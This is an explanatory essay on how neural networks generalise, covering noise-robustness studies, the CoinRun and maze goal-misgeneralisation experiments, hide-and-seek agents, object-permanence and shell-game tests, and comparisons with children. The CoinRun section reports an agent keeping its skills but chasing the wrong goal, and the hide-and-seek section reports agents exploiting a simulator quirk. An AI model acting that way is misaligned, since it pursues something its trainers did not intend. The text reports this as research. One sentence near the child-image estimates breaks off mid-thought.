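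The researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each on pictures with a single type of distortion. Each network did much better than people on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the training helped a little in some cases and hurt performance in others.

To a person, two of the distortions both look like static over a picture. Uniform noise makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels pure black or pure white. A network trained on uniform noise was better than people at recognizing pictures with that noise, but when the same network was trained on salt-and-pepper noise instead, it did no better than chance on uniform noise. Training on uniform noise also failed to prepare a network for salt-and-pepper noise.

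Training on several distortions at once did not prepare networks for a new one. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture, with only one of the two types of noise left out, did well on all eight. On the missing noise they scored between 11% and 14%, while a network trained specifically on that noise scored over 70%. Training on seven or so other kinds of damage, including a closely related noise, had barely helped.

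*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier study of the same problem, suggests that a network may treat noise as part of an object's surface, while a person sees it as a layer in front of the object. If so, a network that learns to allow for one kind of speckle learns only about that kind. The experiment on shuffled noises doesn't directly test this conjecture.

The comparison with people is also limited. The researchers collected no human data on salt-and-pepper noise, and relied on informal comparisons to say that people would cope with it about as well as with uniform noise. That is plausible, but adults have spent years looking through rain, snow and dirty windows, so their success doesn't show that they can generalise without experience of similar conditions.

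Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train a network on all of them. Their work on texture, which appeared a few months later, partly addressed this problem. The network they trained on repainted photographs did better than the ordinary one on every distortion they tried except blur, including uniform noise, though it had never trained on any of them. Removing one shortcut had helped with many odd cases at once. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network, but a network that trained on both sets and then finished its training on the ordinary one reached 77%.

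### The agent that ran past the coin

The networks in the noise experiments failed by giving useless answers. A system can also fail while doing something skilfully. The standard example is another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which used a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it always sat at the far right, against a wall.

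After the agent had learned to play the game well on 100,000 different levels, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

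To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall, where the coin used to be, researchers made that wall passable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

The agent's score makes the failure look milder than it was. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, but probably mostly by accident. The coin is often in the way, and a baseline agent picked it up in 55.5% of levels.

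Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. These levels were of exactly the same kind as the test levels, whereas the noise researchers kept the test noise out of training altogether. This is an important difference between the two tests, whose results seem opposite.

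*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) comes closer to a fair comparison. In it, an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level learned to get coins anywhere. However, in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find cheese in a region around the top right corner still used the location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

### Why a few varied examples can be enough

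A small share of odd cases can have a large effect on training because the loss is much higher on cases the network gets confidently wrong. Take 1,000 training frames, 980 with ordinary scenes and 20 with people crawling. A network that follows the "upright shape with moving legs" rule gives the right answer 99% probability on each ordinary frame, for a total loss of about 10. It gives the right answer only 1% on each crawling frame, for a total of about 92. The crawling frames are 2% of the data but produce about 90% of the loss, and they drive most of the further change in the weights. If only one frame in 10,000 showed a crawler, it would produce about 4% of the loss.

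*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained networks on an artificial task, deciding whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. On some of the training examples, a network could get the right answer with a shortcut, checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. Surprisingly, raising the share of these examples from 50% to 90% made networks more likely to learn the real rule, provided they were large enough. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a network masters the shortcut examples quickly, their loss drops to almost nothing, and it then learns mainly from the exceptions.

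The examples also have to be varied. A network trained on the same picture of a crawling Marine 20 times can keep its old rule and add an exception for that picture. If it is trained on people crawling, rolling, climbing and carrying branches, it needs more and more exceptions, and eventually a broader rule becomes easier to learn. The noise experiment suggests that this may take a lot of variety, since those networks seem to have learned to handle eight kinds of picture without learning a rule that worked on a ninth.

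The number of odd cases a network needs depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games similar to the coin experiment. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

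They also proved a simple result explaining why there should be a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average is at most α below the best. If α is no bigger than ε, training can stop with the wrong goal still in place. For example, if 1% of levels are odd and training stops within 0.02 of the best average, the agent could still have the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the preferences and luck described earlier.

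Engineers can raise the share of odd levels in training without knowing in advance which levels matter. The method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trains more often on levels with high regret, meaning those where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. In one game, where ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be odd, every version of the method worked with 1%. But in the most complicated game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

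The search also can't help if no available level separates the two goals and no edit to a level can produce one that does. For example, a program that searched through variations on walking Marines would never produce a cardboard box.

### Does broad data solve the problem?

Training data need not be limited to six days of walking. Large modern models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and a collection that size will include people under boxes, cows on beaches and a good deal of visual noise. Such pictures break many of the ties between rules that fit ordinary pictures equally well.

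This does work, up to a point. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger set of photographs. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was 52%, twice that of the smaller network, and pairs of these networks disagreed on 25% of the pictures instead of 51%. (The network was bigger as well as better supplied, so data may not deserve all the credit.)

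Broad data might teach a network something general about objects, or it might just turn odd cases into ordinary ones. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned pictures on the web. CLIP models are known for recognising objects in drawings and paintings as well as in photographs. The researchers kept only the natural photographs from a web collection, 57 million in all, and trained a CLIP model on them. It identified 17.8% of the objects in a cleaned-up set of drawings, paintings and other renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, the score rose to 40.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs.

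So most of CLIP's skill with drawings came from training on drawings. More photographs didn't close the gap. At every size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, a model trained only on photographs scored about 40% as well on most sets of renditions as one trained on an equally large mixed collection. But the more photographs a model was trained on, the fewer drawings it needed to reach a given score, roughly as one would expect of a child who has spent years looking at real dogs before opening a picture book.

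In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on pictures that combined two properties, such as colour and shape, but left out some of the combinations. With four colours and four shapes, for example, a network might see eight of the 16 possible combinations. Training on more colours and shapes, or on more of the possible combinations, helped the networks handle the ones they hadn't seen, but adding more pictures of the same combinations didn't. When the training data had little variety, the networks relied on misleading features.

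With enough variety, the networks began to represent a picture as the sum of one part for its colour and another for its shape. Such a network can work out the representation of a red circle it has never seen by taking that of a red square, adding that of a blue circle and subtracting that of a blue square. Uselis and colleagues proved that with this kind of representation, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to get all the rest right. Large pretrained models such as CLIP did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure. For the Marines' detector, this suggests recording many postures with many kinds of cover rather than filming people walking for a seventh day.

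Models that learn from both pictures and text also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns found in real pictures, and the patterns often misled even the best models of the time. Further training on artificial examples of some patterns made a model better at handling others it hadn't trained on, unlike the networks trained on particular kinds of noise, which didn't improve on other kinds. It also made the model somewhat worse overall, possibly because some of the shortcuts it stopped using had helped it answer ordinary questions correctly.

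## What do machines learn about hiding from playing hide-and-seek?

In the experiments described so far, engineers chose the pictures and game levels that the networks learned from. In hide-and-seek, the players set problems for each other, because each good hiding place forces the seekers to search better. Several research groups have had programs play the game in simulated worlds, and their results give some evidence of what the programs learn and whether it helps them with other tasks.

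### Shelters, ramps and riding on boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's attempt, which is the best known. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that the other team couldn't shift it.

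Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of them, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the arena, but they got no points for touching a box or a ramp.

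The agents started with random weights and learned by playing against copies of themselves. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers were dragging ramps up to the shelters and jumping in. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

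The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. The hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes too.

A child playing one game a minute, day and night, would take about 48 years to play 25 million games and more than 700 years to play 380 million. Rats need far less practice. In 2019, Annika Reinhold and colleagues in Berlin reported in Science that they had taught six rats to play hide-and-seek with a person, rewarding them with tickling and rough play instead of food. Within a few weeks, all six learned to seek and five also learned to hide. They tended to stay quiet while hiding and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones. Unlike the agents, though, a rat starts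 with a brain shaped by evolution and some experience of moving around.

The agents had some help. They received the positions, sizes and speeds of the things in view as numbers, so they didn't have to learn to interpret images. During training, a second network that estimated how well each game was going received information about the entire arena, including whatever was out of the agents' sight. When Baker and colleagues withheld that hidden information from the second network, the agents didn't learn to defend against ramps with the same amount of computing.

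The agents also reached more stages when their arenas were more varied. With random walls, they reached all six, even with one player on each side and boxes of a fixed number and shape. Without walls they reached four, and in the least varied arena only two. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn broader rules from more varied examples, although removing the walls also took away useful places to hide.

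### Did the practice help with other tasks?

Baker and colleagues tested the trained agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of object and the same actions. They compared them with agents that had no earlier training and with agents that had trained by exploring for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking several boxes in the right order, and moving boxes to marked sites.

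The other two results are more surprising. One task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of games. Agents with that experience learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended up no better at the task.

The last task tested object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists while it is out of sight. The agent watched six boxes slide left or right behind walls, and a small added classifier predicted from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than those trained by exploring. Agents from the earliest stage, when the players only ran and chased, did much better than all the others, but further play erased the advantage. Perhaps remembering what is behind a wall matters more in a chase than in a contest over ramps.

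Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were so closely tied to the original game that further training couldn't easily reuse them. A child who had built dens out of sofa cushions would probably need less help to build one around a chair, but nobody gave children these tasks.

### Hiding a tomato

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, built Cache, a game in which players hide objects instead of themselves. One agent explores a realistic simulated room and hides an object, such as a tomato or a cup, perhaps in a drawer or behind a television. A second agent then looks for it. Both see the room through a simulated camera.

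The hider took the seeker into account only because the researchers built in a step that simulates a seeker's search for each of several possible hiding places and favours the places that take longest to find. After 4.5 million training games, human seekers found 77% of the objects that the hider had hidden in its training rooms, compared with 80% of those that other people had hidden there. In rooms the hider hadn't trained in, people found 90% of its objects, so some of its skill was probably specific to the familiar rooms.

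Weihs and colleagues were more interested in what the network had learned along the way. They froze its weights and trained a linear classifier, a simple formula that weights and adds up the network's internal numbers, to answer questions about the scene. If such a simple formula works on new rooms and objects, the network must hold the information in an accessible form. They applied this test to three kinds of knowledge:

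- **Containment.** After the hider had moved an object either into or behind something else, the classifier could tell which with 71.5% accuracy. The best comparison network managed 63.4%.
- **Free space.** The agent turned on the spot, and the classifier judged whether the previous view had more room to move in than the current one. It was right about 85% of the time.
- **Object permanence.** When an object moved completely out of sight behind something, the classifier inferred its position with 64% accuracy, against 59.6% for the best comparison.

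These gains are modest, and the information had little effect on what the agent did. In another test, the researchers let a seeker see the hidden object, forced it to turn away, and recorded which way it turned next. Its odds of turning back towards the object were only about 8% higher than a control agent's. If the control agent turned back towards it half the time, the seeker would have done so about 52% of the time.

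### When hiding is too easy

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) investigated which features of the game make an agent learn something useful. They trained hiders against a seeker that followed fixed rules. The hiders saw only a first-person view and earned reward for surviving. The researchers then changed the rules of the game and checked whether a classifier could predict from the hider's network whether the seeker could see the hider.

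The standard hider survived 45% of its games, and the classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 64% for an untrained network. When the seeker searched places in a random order, the hider survived only 23% of its games, but the classifier was right 95% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was lowest with a faster hider that was also rewarded for staying out of view. That hider survived 33% of its games, but the classifier was right only 63% of the time, barely better than the 60% for an untrained network.

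The game was meant to teach hiders to tell whether they are visible, but a hider that can outrun the seeker has less need to learn this because speed also earns it reward. Too great a handicap didn't help either. A slow hider survived only about 1% of its games, and the classifier scored 81%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage is best, though they tried only seven versions of the game and the pattern among them isn't very clear.

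### Many games instead of one

DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in a simulated world called XLand (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*), whereas OpenAI's agents played one game hundreds of millions of times. A computer generated XLand's landscapes, objects and goals, and kept adjusting the mix of games to suit what the agents could currently do.

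Each goal combined simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it, or the opposites of these relations. One game might reward a player for holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Hide-and-seek can be described very briefly in this scheme, with "I see my opponent" as the seeker's goal and "my opponent does not see me" as the hider's.

The researchers kept hide-and-seek out of training, but the agents still performed well when tested on it. They also did well at tag and capture the flag. They earned at least some reward in every held-out test that a person could solve, although an agent can earn some reward without playing well. When an agent needed more practice on a new task, about 30 minutes of extra training could greatly improve its performance, whereas an agent starting from scratch often failed completely. Those 30 minutes covered 100 million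 time steps, or more than 110,000 full-length games.

So agents trained on many games could handle hide-and-seek, while agents trained only on hide-and-seek gained little from it on other tasks. This suggests that variety matters more than repetition, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. Stooke and colleagues built hide-and-seek from the same list of relations as the training games, so it was new mainly in how it combined them. XLand agents also received their goal as part of their input, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions.

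The latest agents have another source of variety in the enormous amount of text and pictures they have already learned from. *AgentGarten* (2026) put such agents into a version of OpenAI's game with one hider and one seeker, who took turns and received no object coordinates. One hider blocked an entrance with a panel. One seeker carried a ramp to a wall and climbed over. Another seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

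OpenAI's seekers needed about 100 million games to start using ramps. The newer agents could draw on what people have written about ramps and walls, very likely including accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which was widely reported. Their success therefore shows that a model can act on general knowledge in an unfamiliar arena, but not that it could have worked out the trick by itself.

### Keeping track of what is out of sight

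Several recent tests measure whether a system can follow one particular object through a video, which is different from knowing from text that a ball stays in a closed box. These tests are easier than the giggling box in one respect, because they generally show the object before it disappears.

In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 short videos in which objects pass out of view and then behave either normally or impossibly. A ball might vanish behind a screen or roll through a brick. The videos come in sets of four, and what is possible in one pair is impossible in the other, so that it is hard to succeed by noticing a superficial feature. A viewer who guesses gets 50% right.

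People judged 96% of the main videos correctly, and close to 100% of those about object permanence. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best chatbot-style model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. The comparison somewhat favoured the models, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result across many settings. V-JEPA 2 had scored 87% on an older test with simpler scenes.

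Later work has examined the internal features of video models for knowledge that might not show up in their answers. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers on these features in several models, including three that generate video, and got roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) got about 58% from a large version of V-JEPA 2. These are specialised video models, so we can't infer from their results how the newest general-purpose models would do.

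Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, traced one such failure to one part of V-JEPA 2. The model's encoder turns the visible parts of a video into internal features, and its predictor fills in the features of the missing parts. They covered a moving ball and checked whether the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball or the scene without it. At first it was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases, but about a quarter of a second later it was in none.

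When a ball went into a box that then closed, the features from V-JEPA 2's encoder still showed what was inside for several seconds, but its predictor hardly used this information. After brief extra training on artificial scenes in which balls went into boxes that later opened, the predictor correctly predicted the ball in 100% of cases, up from 5%. It still predicted that boxes that had never held a ball would be empty. The model could learn about containers quite easily, but it hadn't done so in its original training.

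The extra training also raised the model's score on the older physics test from 84% to 93%, but so did training on scenes without containers. Xie and Alanwar conclude that, for these models, the test score doesn't track whether the predictor forecasts that a hidden object will remain.

A similar problem affects programs that generate video. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built 150 kinds of animated scene about hidden or solid objects and used them to train a video generator. Human raters then compared its continuations with those of 13 other models. The trained model ranked first among the four that continue a video directly, and third overall. But the test scenes were of the same 150 kinds as the training scenes, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of hiding place.

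### The shell game

In a shell game, someone puts a ball under one of three identical cups and then swaps the cups around. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, found that models had been doing well on an existing set of such videos partly because some of the cups looked different or were transparent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set but only 31% on the videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing would give 33%.

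Most models could locate the ball when the cups stayed still, but their accuracy fell sharply after a single swap. Some produced a logical list of moves that hadn't happened. When another test marked each swap with an arrow, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56%, so part of the difficulty was detecting the swaps.

By November 2026, the best models had improved a great deal. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on videos of cups and on the shell game from *MET-Bench* (2025), which shows each swap as a separate picture.

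| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% | 98% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol, answering at once | 30% | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100% | 37% | 92% | 38% |
| The same model, redesigned and trained | 100% | 91% | 99.6% | 99% |

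GPT-6 Sol did no better than chance when it had to answer at once, but it did well when it could write out its reasoning first. It followed 50 swaps pictured separately more reliably than 16 swaps on video, which again suggests that seeing what moved is harder for it than remembering where the ball went. Ye and colleagues treat the game as effortless for people but give no human scores, and many people would probably lose track of the ball over 50 swaps.

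Comparing the two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, helps separate the effect of training data from that of design. Both were trained on the same kinds of game, with up to 8 swaps for the cups and up to 30 for the shells. The ordinary version did well on short games but little better than chance on longer ones. Its layers process the video in a fixed sequence. As the swaps went on, the ball's position appeared only in deeper and deeper layers, and after about ten swaps it didn't appear in any.

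The redesigned version lets a layer reuse its own earlier results, so it can update the ball's position as the video goes on without running out of layers. It still got 84% right after 100 swaps, more than three times as many as in any of its training games. In a separate experiment, doubling the amount of shell-game training helped the ordinary version only with games no longer than those it had trained on. It scored at least 90% on games of up to 30 swaps, but only 20% to 44% at 50 swaps.

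## Do image-recognition systems still cope worse than people with unfamiliar pictures?

Most comparisons between human and machine vision use single still pictures, so they don't test the memory needed to follow a ball under moving cups. The results have changed a great deal since 2018. Networks trained on about a million photographs cope much worse than people with heavy visual noise, and worse even than children aged four to six. The best networks trained on pictures from the web now match or beat people on artificial distortions that the networks probably hadn't seen before, though they tend to get different pictures wrong than people do. It is less clear whether they do as well with unusual sights from everyday life.

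### How researchers measure the gap

The most common way to test this is to damage pictures that a network can normally recognise. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Other researchers use undamaged photographs of objects in odd poses and places, such as those in ObjectNet. Researchers can easily control the difficulty of damaged pictures, but ObjectNet's photographs are closer to what a system might receive from a camera.

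A raw score on either test can mislead, because networks that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on odd ones too. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers plot many networks' scores on ordinary photographs against their scores on the odd pictures and draw a line through the points. A network's effective robustness is its actual score on the odd pictures minus the score the line predicts. Suppose networks that get 75% of ordinary photographs right typically get 40% of the odd ones. A network that scores 75% and 52% has an effective robustness of 12 percentage points. Another that scores 85% and 52% has none if the line predicts 52% for networks that get 85% of ordinary photographs right.

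Accuracy also can't show whether two observers make the same mistakes. For that, researchers use error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 12% of pictures instead of 4%. κ would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures, and 0 if their mistakes overlapped only as much as chance predicts.

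### Children against networks

When Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on salt-and-pepper noise in 2018, they had no human results for comparison. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) later provided some, from a study of 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise to prevent an after-image. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons, with no time limit.

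The table shows the share of pictures that some of the groups and networks got right as more pixels turned black or white. Guessing would get about 6% right.

| Observer | Training pictures | No noise | 10% of pixels | 20% of pixels | 35% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | – | 71% | 56% | 58% | 31% |
| Adults | – | 96% | 84% | 72% | 53% |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 98% | 15% | 6% | 8% |
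| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 99% | 70% | 29% | 8% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 99% | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

Huber and colleagues chose ResNeXt because it was among the most robust networks trained on ImageNet alone. It beat the youngest children on clean pictures and under mild noise, but under heavy noise its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the children still got nearly a third right. Much of the children's trouble with clean pictures came from a few categories. They recognised only 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults with aeroplanes. At the heaviest noise, the children kept 43% of their noise-free accuracy, while adults kept 55% and ResNeXt 8%.

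The networks trained on more pictures did better than adults under heavy noise, but not with every kind of damage. In a second experiment, the researchers shifted small parts of each picture until it looked smeared. At the strongest setting, adults got 55% right, the youngest children 29%, ResNeXt 26% and SWAG 23%. Each network saw only 80 pictures at each setting, so the small gap between the children and ResNeXt means little. The adults' lead is much too large to be explained by the small sample, and SWAG trailed them despite having been trained on 3.6 billion pictures.

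The choice of pictures slightly favoured people. To avoid frustrating the children, Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. They didn't remove photographs that were hard for networks.

Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, found that children as young as three could identify objects shown for a tenth of a second, even when the pictures were sparse or disrupted. The networks they tested matched the children only after training on more examples of objects than a child could ever experience. Vlad Ayzenberg said in a Temple University press release (2025) that the researchers had expected the task to be very hard for young children because it was designed for adults.

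*Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), an earlier conference paper on this work, makes a weaker claim about three-year-olds. The 128 children saw outlines that were complete, distorted or full of gaps, and chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance with every kind of outline at every display time. Three-year-olds did so at every display time only with complete outlines. They beat chance with distorted outlines only at 0.2 seconds, and with gaps only at 0.25 seconds. The networks matched children only at the shortest display times or in the hardest conditions, and then mostly the youngest children.

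The comparison is uneven because the networks learned each object from photographs and then had to recognise it in outline, while most preschoolers have seen many line drawings in picture books and colouring books. Most of CLIP's skill with drawings came from training on drawings, so some of the children's advantage may also come from having seen them.

Young children's vision also differs from adults' in some ways. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (2024) used photographs reduced to patches of two tones, which are hard to recognise. Once adults have seen the original photograph, they automatically see the object in the two-tone version. Children under about seven to nine didn't, even when they had seen the original a moment before. When asked to point to a hat, some four- and five-year-olds picked a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. The best of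 three neural networks behaved much like children of that age. So children learn to recognise objects despite noise well before they can use their knowledge of a particular scene to make sense of a degraded copy.

### How many pictures has a five-year-old seen?

In *Out-of-distribution robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2021) used a rough calculation to try to rule out the possibility that children resist noise simply because they have seen more images than the networks. If a child sees a new image every two seconds while awake, a child of four to six has seen about 50 million. Standard ImageNet training shows a network 117 million images, by going through 1.3 million photographs 90 times.

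But these figures count every presentation, including repeats. The network saw the same 1.3 million photographs over and over. The child would have seen nearly 40 times as many different pictures if her 50 million images were all distinct, but many are near-repeats, since 20 minutes at breakfast would count as 600 images of much the same table. Repeats still have some value, because a child sees the table from different angles and training programs usually crop or recolour a photograph a little differently on each pass.

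The 2023 paper gives a range for the number of images a child has seen by age five. By then, she has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has moved her eyes to a new spot about 254 million times. Counting every such glance as an image gives the highest estimate. Counting one roughly every second gives 85 million, and one every eight seconds or so gives 10.6 million. The lowest estimate is 4.2 million, which Huber and colleagues describe as one image a minute. They seem to have counted every sixtieth glance, which is about one every 23 seconds. One a minute would give only about 1.7 million, not far above the number of different photographs in ImageNet.

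So the children's advantage over ResNeXt is weak evidence that they learn more from less. On most of these estimates, they had seen more distinct images than ResNeXt had. Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that BiT-M, with its 14 million training pictures, is roughly in line with the children if one counts distinct pictures. By my calculation from their figures

One image-recognition system got 51% of moderately and heavily damaged pictures right, compared with 43% for children aged four to six and 56% for those aged seven to nine.

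The comparison with SWAG favours people more clearly. SWAG scored 66% on the same damaged pictures, about level with the 64% scored by 13- to 15-year-olds. But it had been shown images 7.2 billion times in training, while the teenagers had made at most about 780 million glances in their lives.

### When the test pictures stop being unfamiliar

The networks that beat adults on noisy pictures may have been trained on many such pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that training on distorted pictures has made ImageNet-C a poor test of modern models. Many of these models are trained on LAION, an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the web. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, they easily found grainy, blurred and badly compressed pictures much like those in the test.

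A good score may reflect familiarity instead of an ability to generalise if the same kinds of damage are common in the training data, even if the test photographs themselves never leaked into it. A similar problem had already arisen with smaller networks, which engineers had tried to make more robust by altering their training pictures. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that these methods worked well only because the alterations resembled those in ImageNet-C.

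They therefore built a new test from six artificial distortions that should be very rare on the web. To check how unfamiliar the distorted pictures were, they used a standard measure of how far apart two picture collections are in a network's internal features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new pictures and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on the new pictures, but this is weaker evidence that the pictures were unfamiliar, since a familiar kind of picture can still be hard to recognise.

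The test covers 16 categories, such as birds, boats and chairs, with 273 photographs in each. Applying six distortions at five strengths gives about 131,000 pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on them, and tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. Nineteen university students also completed a total of 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory. The students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two more to click on an answer, and earned a bonus for good scores.

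| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Best model against best person | One network, before and after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | About level | 45% → 81% |
| Glitched | Horizontal strips shift and their colours separate | About level | 70% → 97% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes replace the original detail | About level, with people ahead at the strongest setting | 51% → 94% |
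| Geometric shapes | Overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it | Model well ahead | 64% → 90% |
| Stickers | Patches of other pictures cover it | Model well ahead | 25% → 67% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | Model well ahead | 88% → 98% |

In 2018, people were far better than models at recognizing distorted images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, even on distortions that were probably not in the models' training data. This is strong evidence that networks can handle kinds of distortion they weren't trained on.

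The last column of the table complicates that conclusion. It gives results for a large network that had already learned from about two billion web pictures and was then trained on 336,000 distorted photographs. The further training made it much better on all six distortions. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the damaged pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects. It also shows that unfamiliarity had still greatly reduced a strong network's performance, and that training on distorted photographs recovered much of the loss.

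The main result compares the best model with the best person for each distortion, and the best model may not have been the same one each time. People still did better than most of the models on mosaic and glitched pictures. But picking the best person probably also overstates how well people do. If the trials were spread evenly, each student would have seen only about 20 pictures at each strength of each distortion, so a top score would be partly due to luck.

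The distortions won't stay unfamiliar to these systems forever. Li and colleagues have published the test pictures and asked developers not to train on them, but training sets scraped from the web could include them anyway.

### Are these the right kinds of oddity?

Li and colleagues had to use pictures that people don't see in everyday life, such as a dog made of bent vertical lines, because web-trained models have probably seen all the realistic kinds of image damage. Everyday pictures are more often unusual because of what they show. A picture of a somersaulting Marine or a cow on a beach can be unusual even when it is sharp and well lit.

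There is less reason for confidence about unusual viewpoints. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which even state-of-the-art systems made surprising mistakes about objects seen from such angles. A model that can recognise an object covered in stickers might still fail to recognise a chair from below.

Another objection is that people get too little time to look. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026), eight people sorted pictures into eight categories. After seeing a picture for 17 milliseconds, they were right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. At 267 milliseconds they reached 95% on clean pictures, 91% on noisy ones and 87% on blurred ones. A longer look might have helped with the noisy and blurred pictures.

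The 0.3-second limit that Huber and colleagues set probably reduced people's accuracy very little on clean pictures and somewhat more on damaged ones. The students in the LAION-C experiment had more than eight times as long, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the models' lead.

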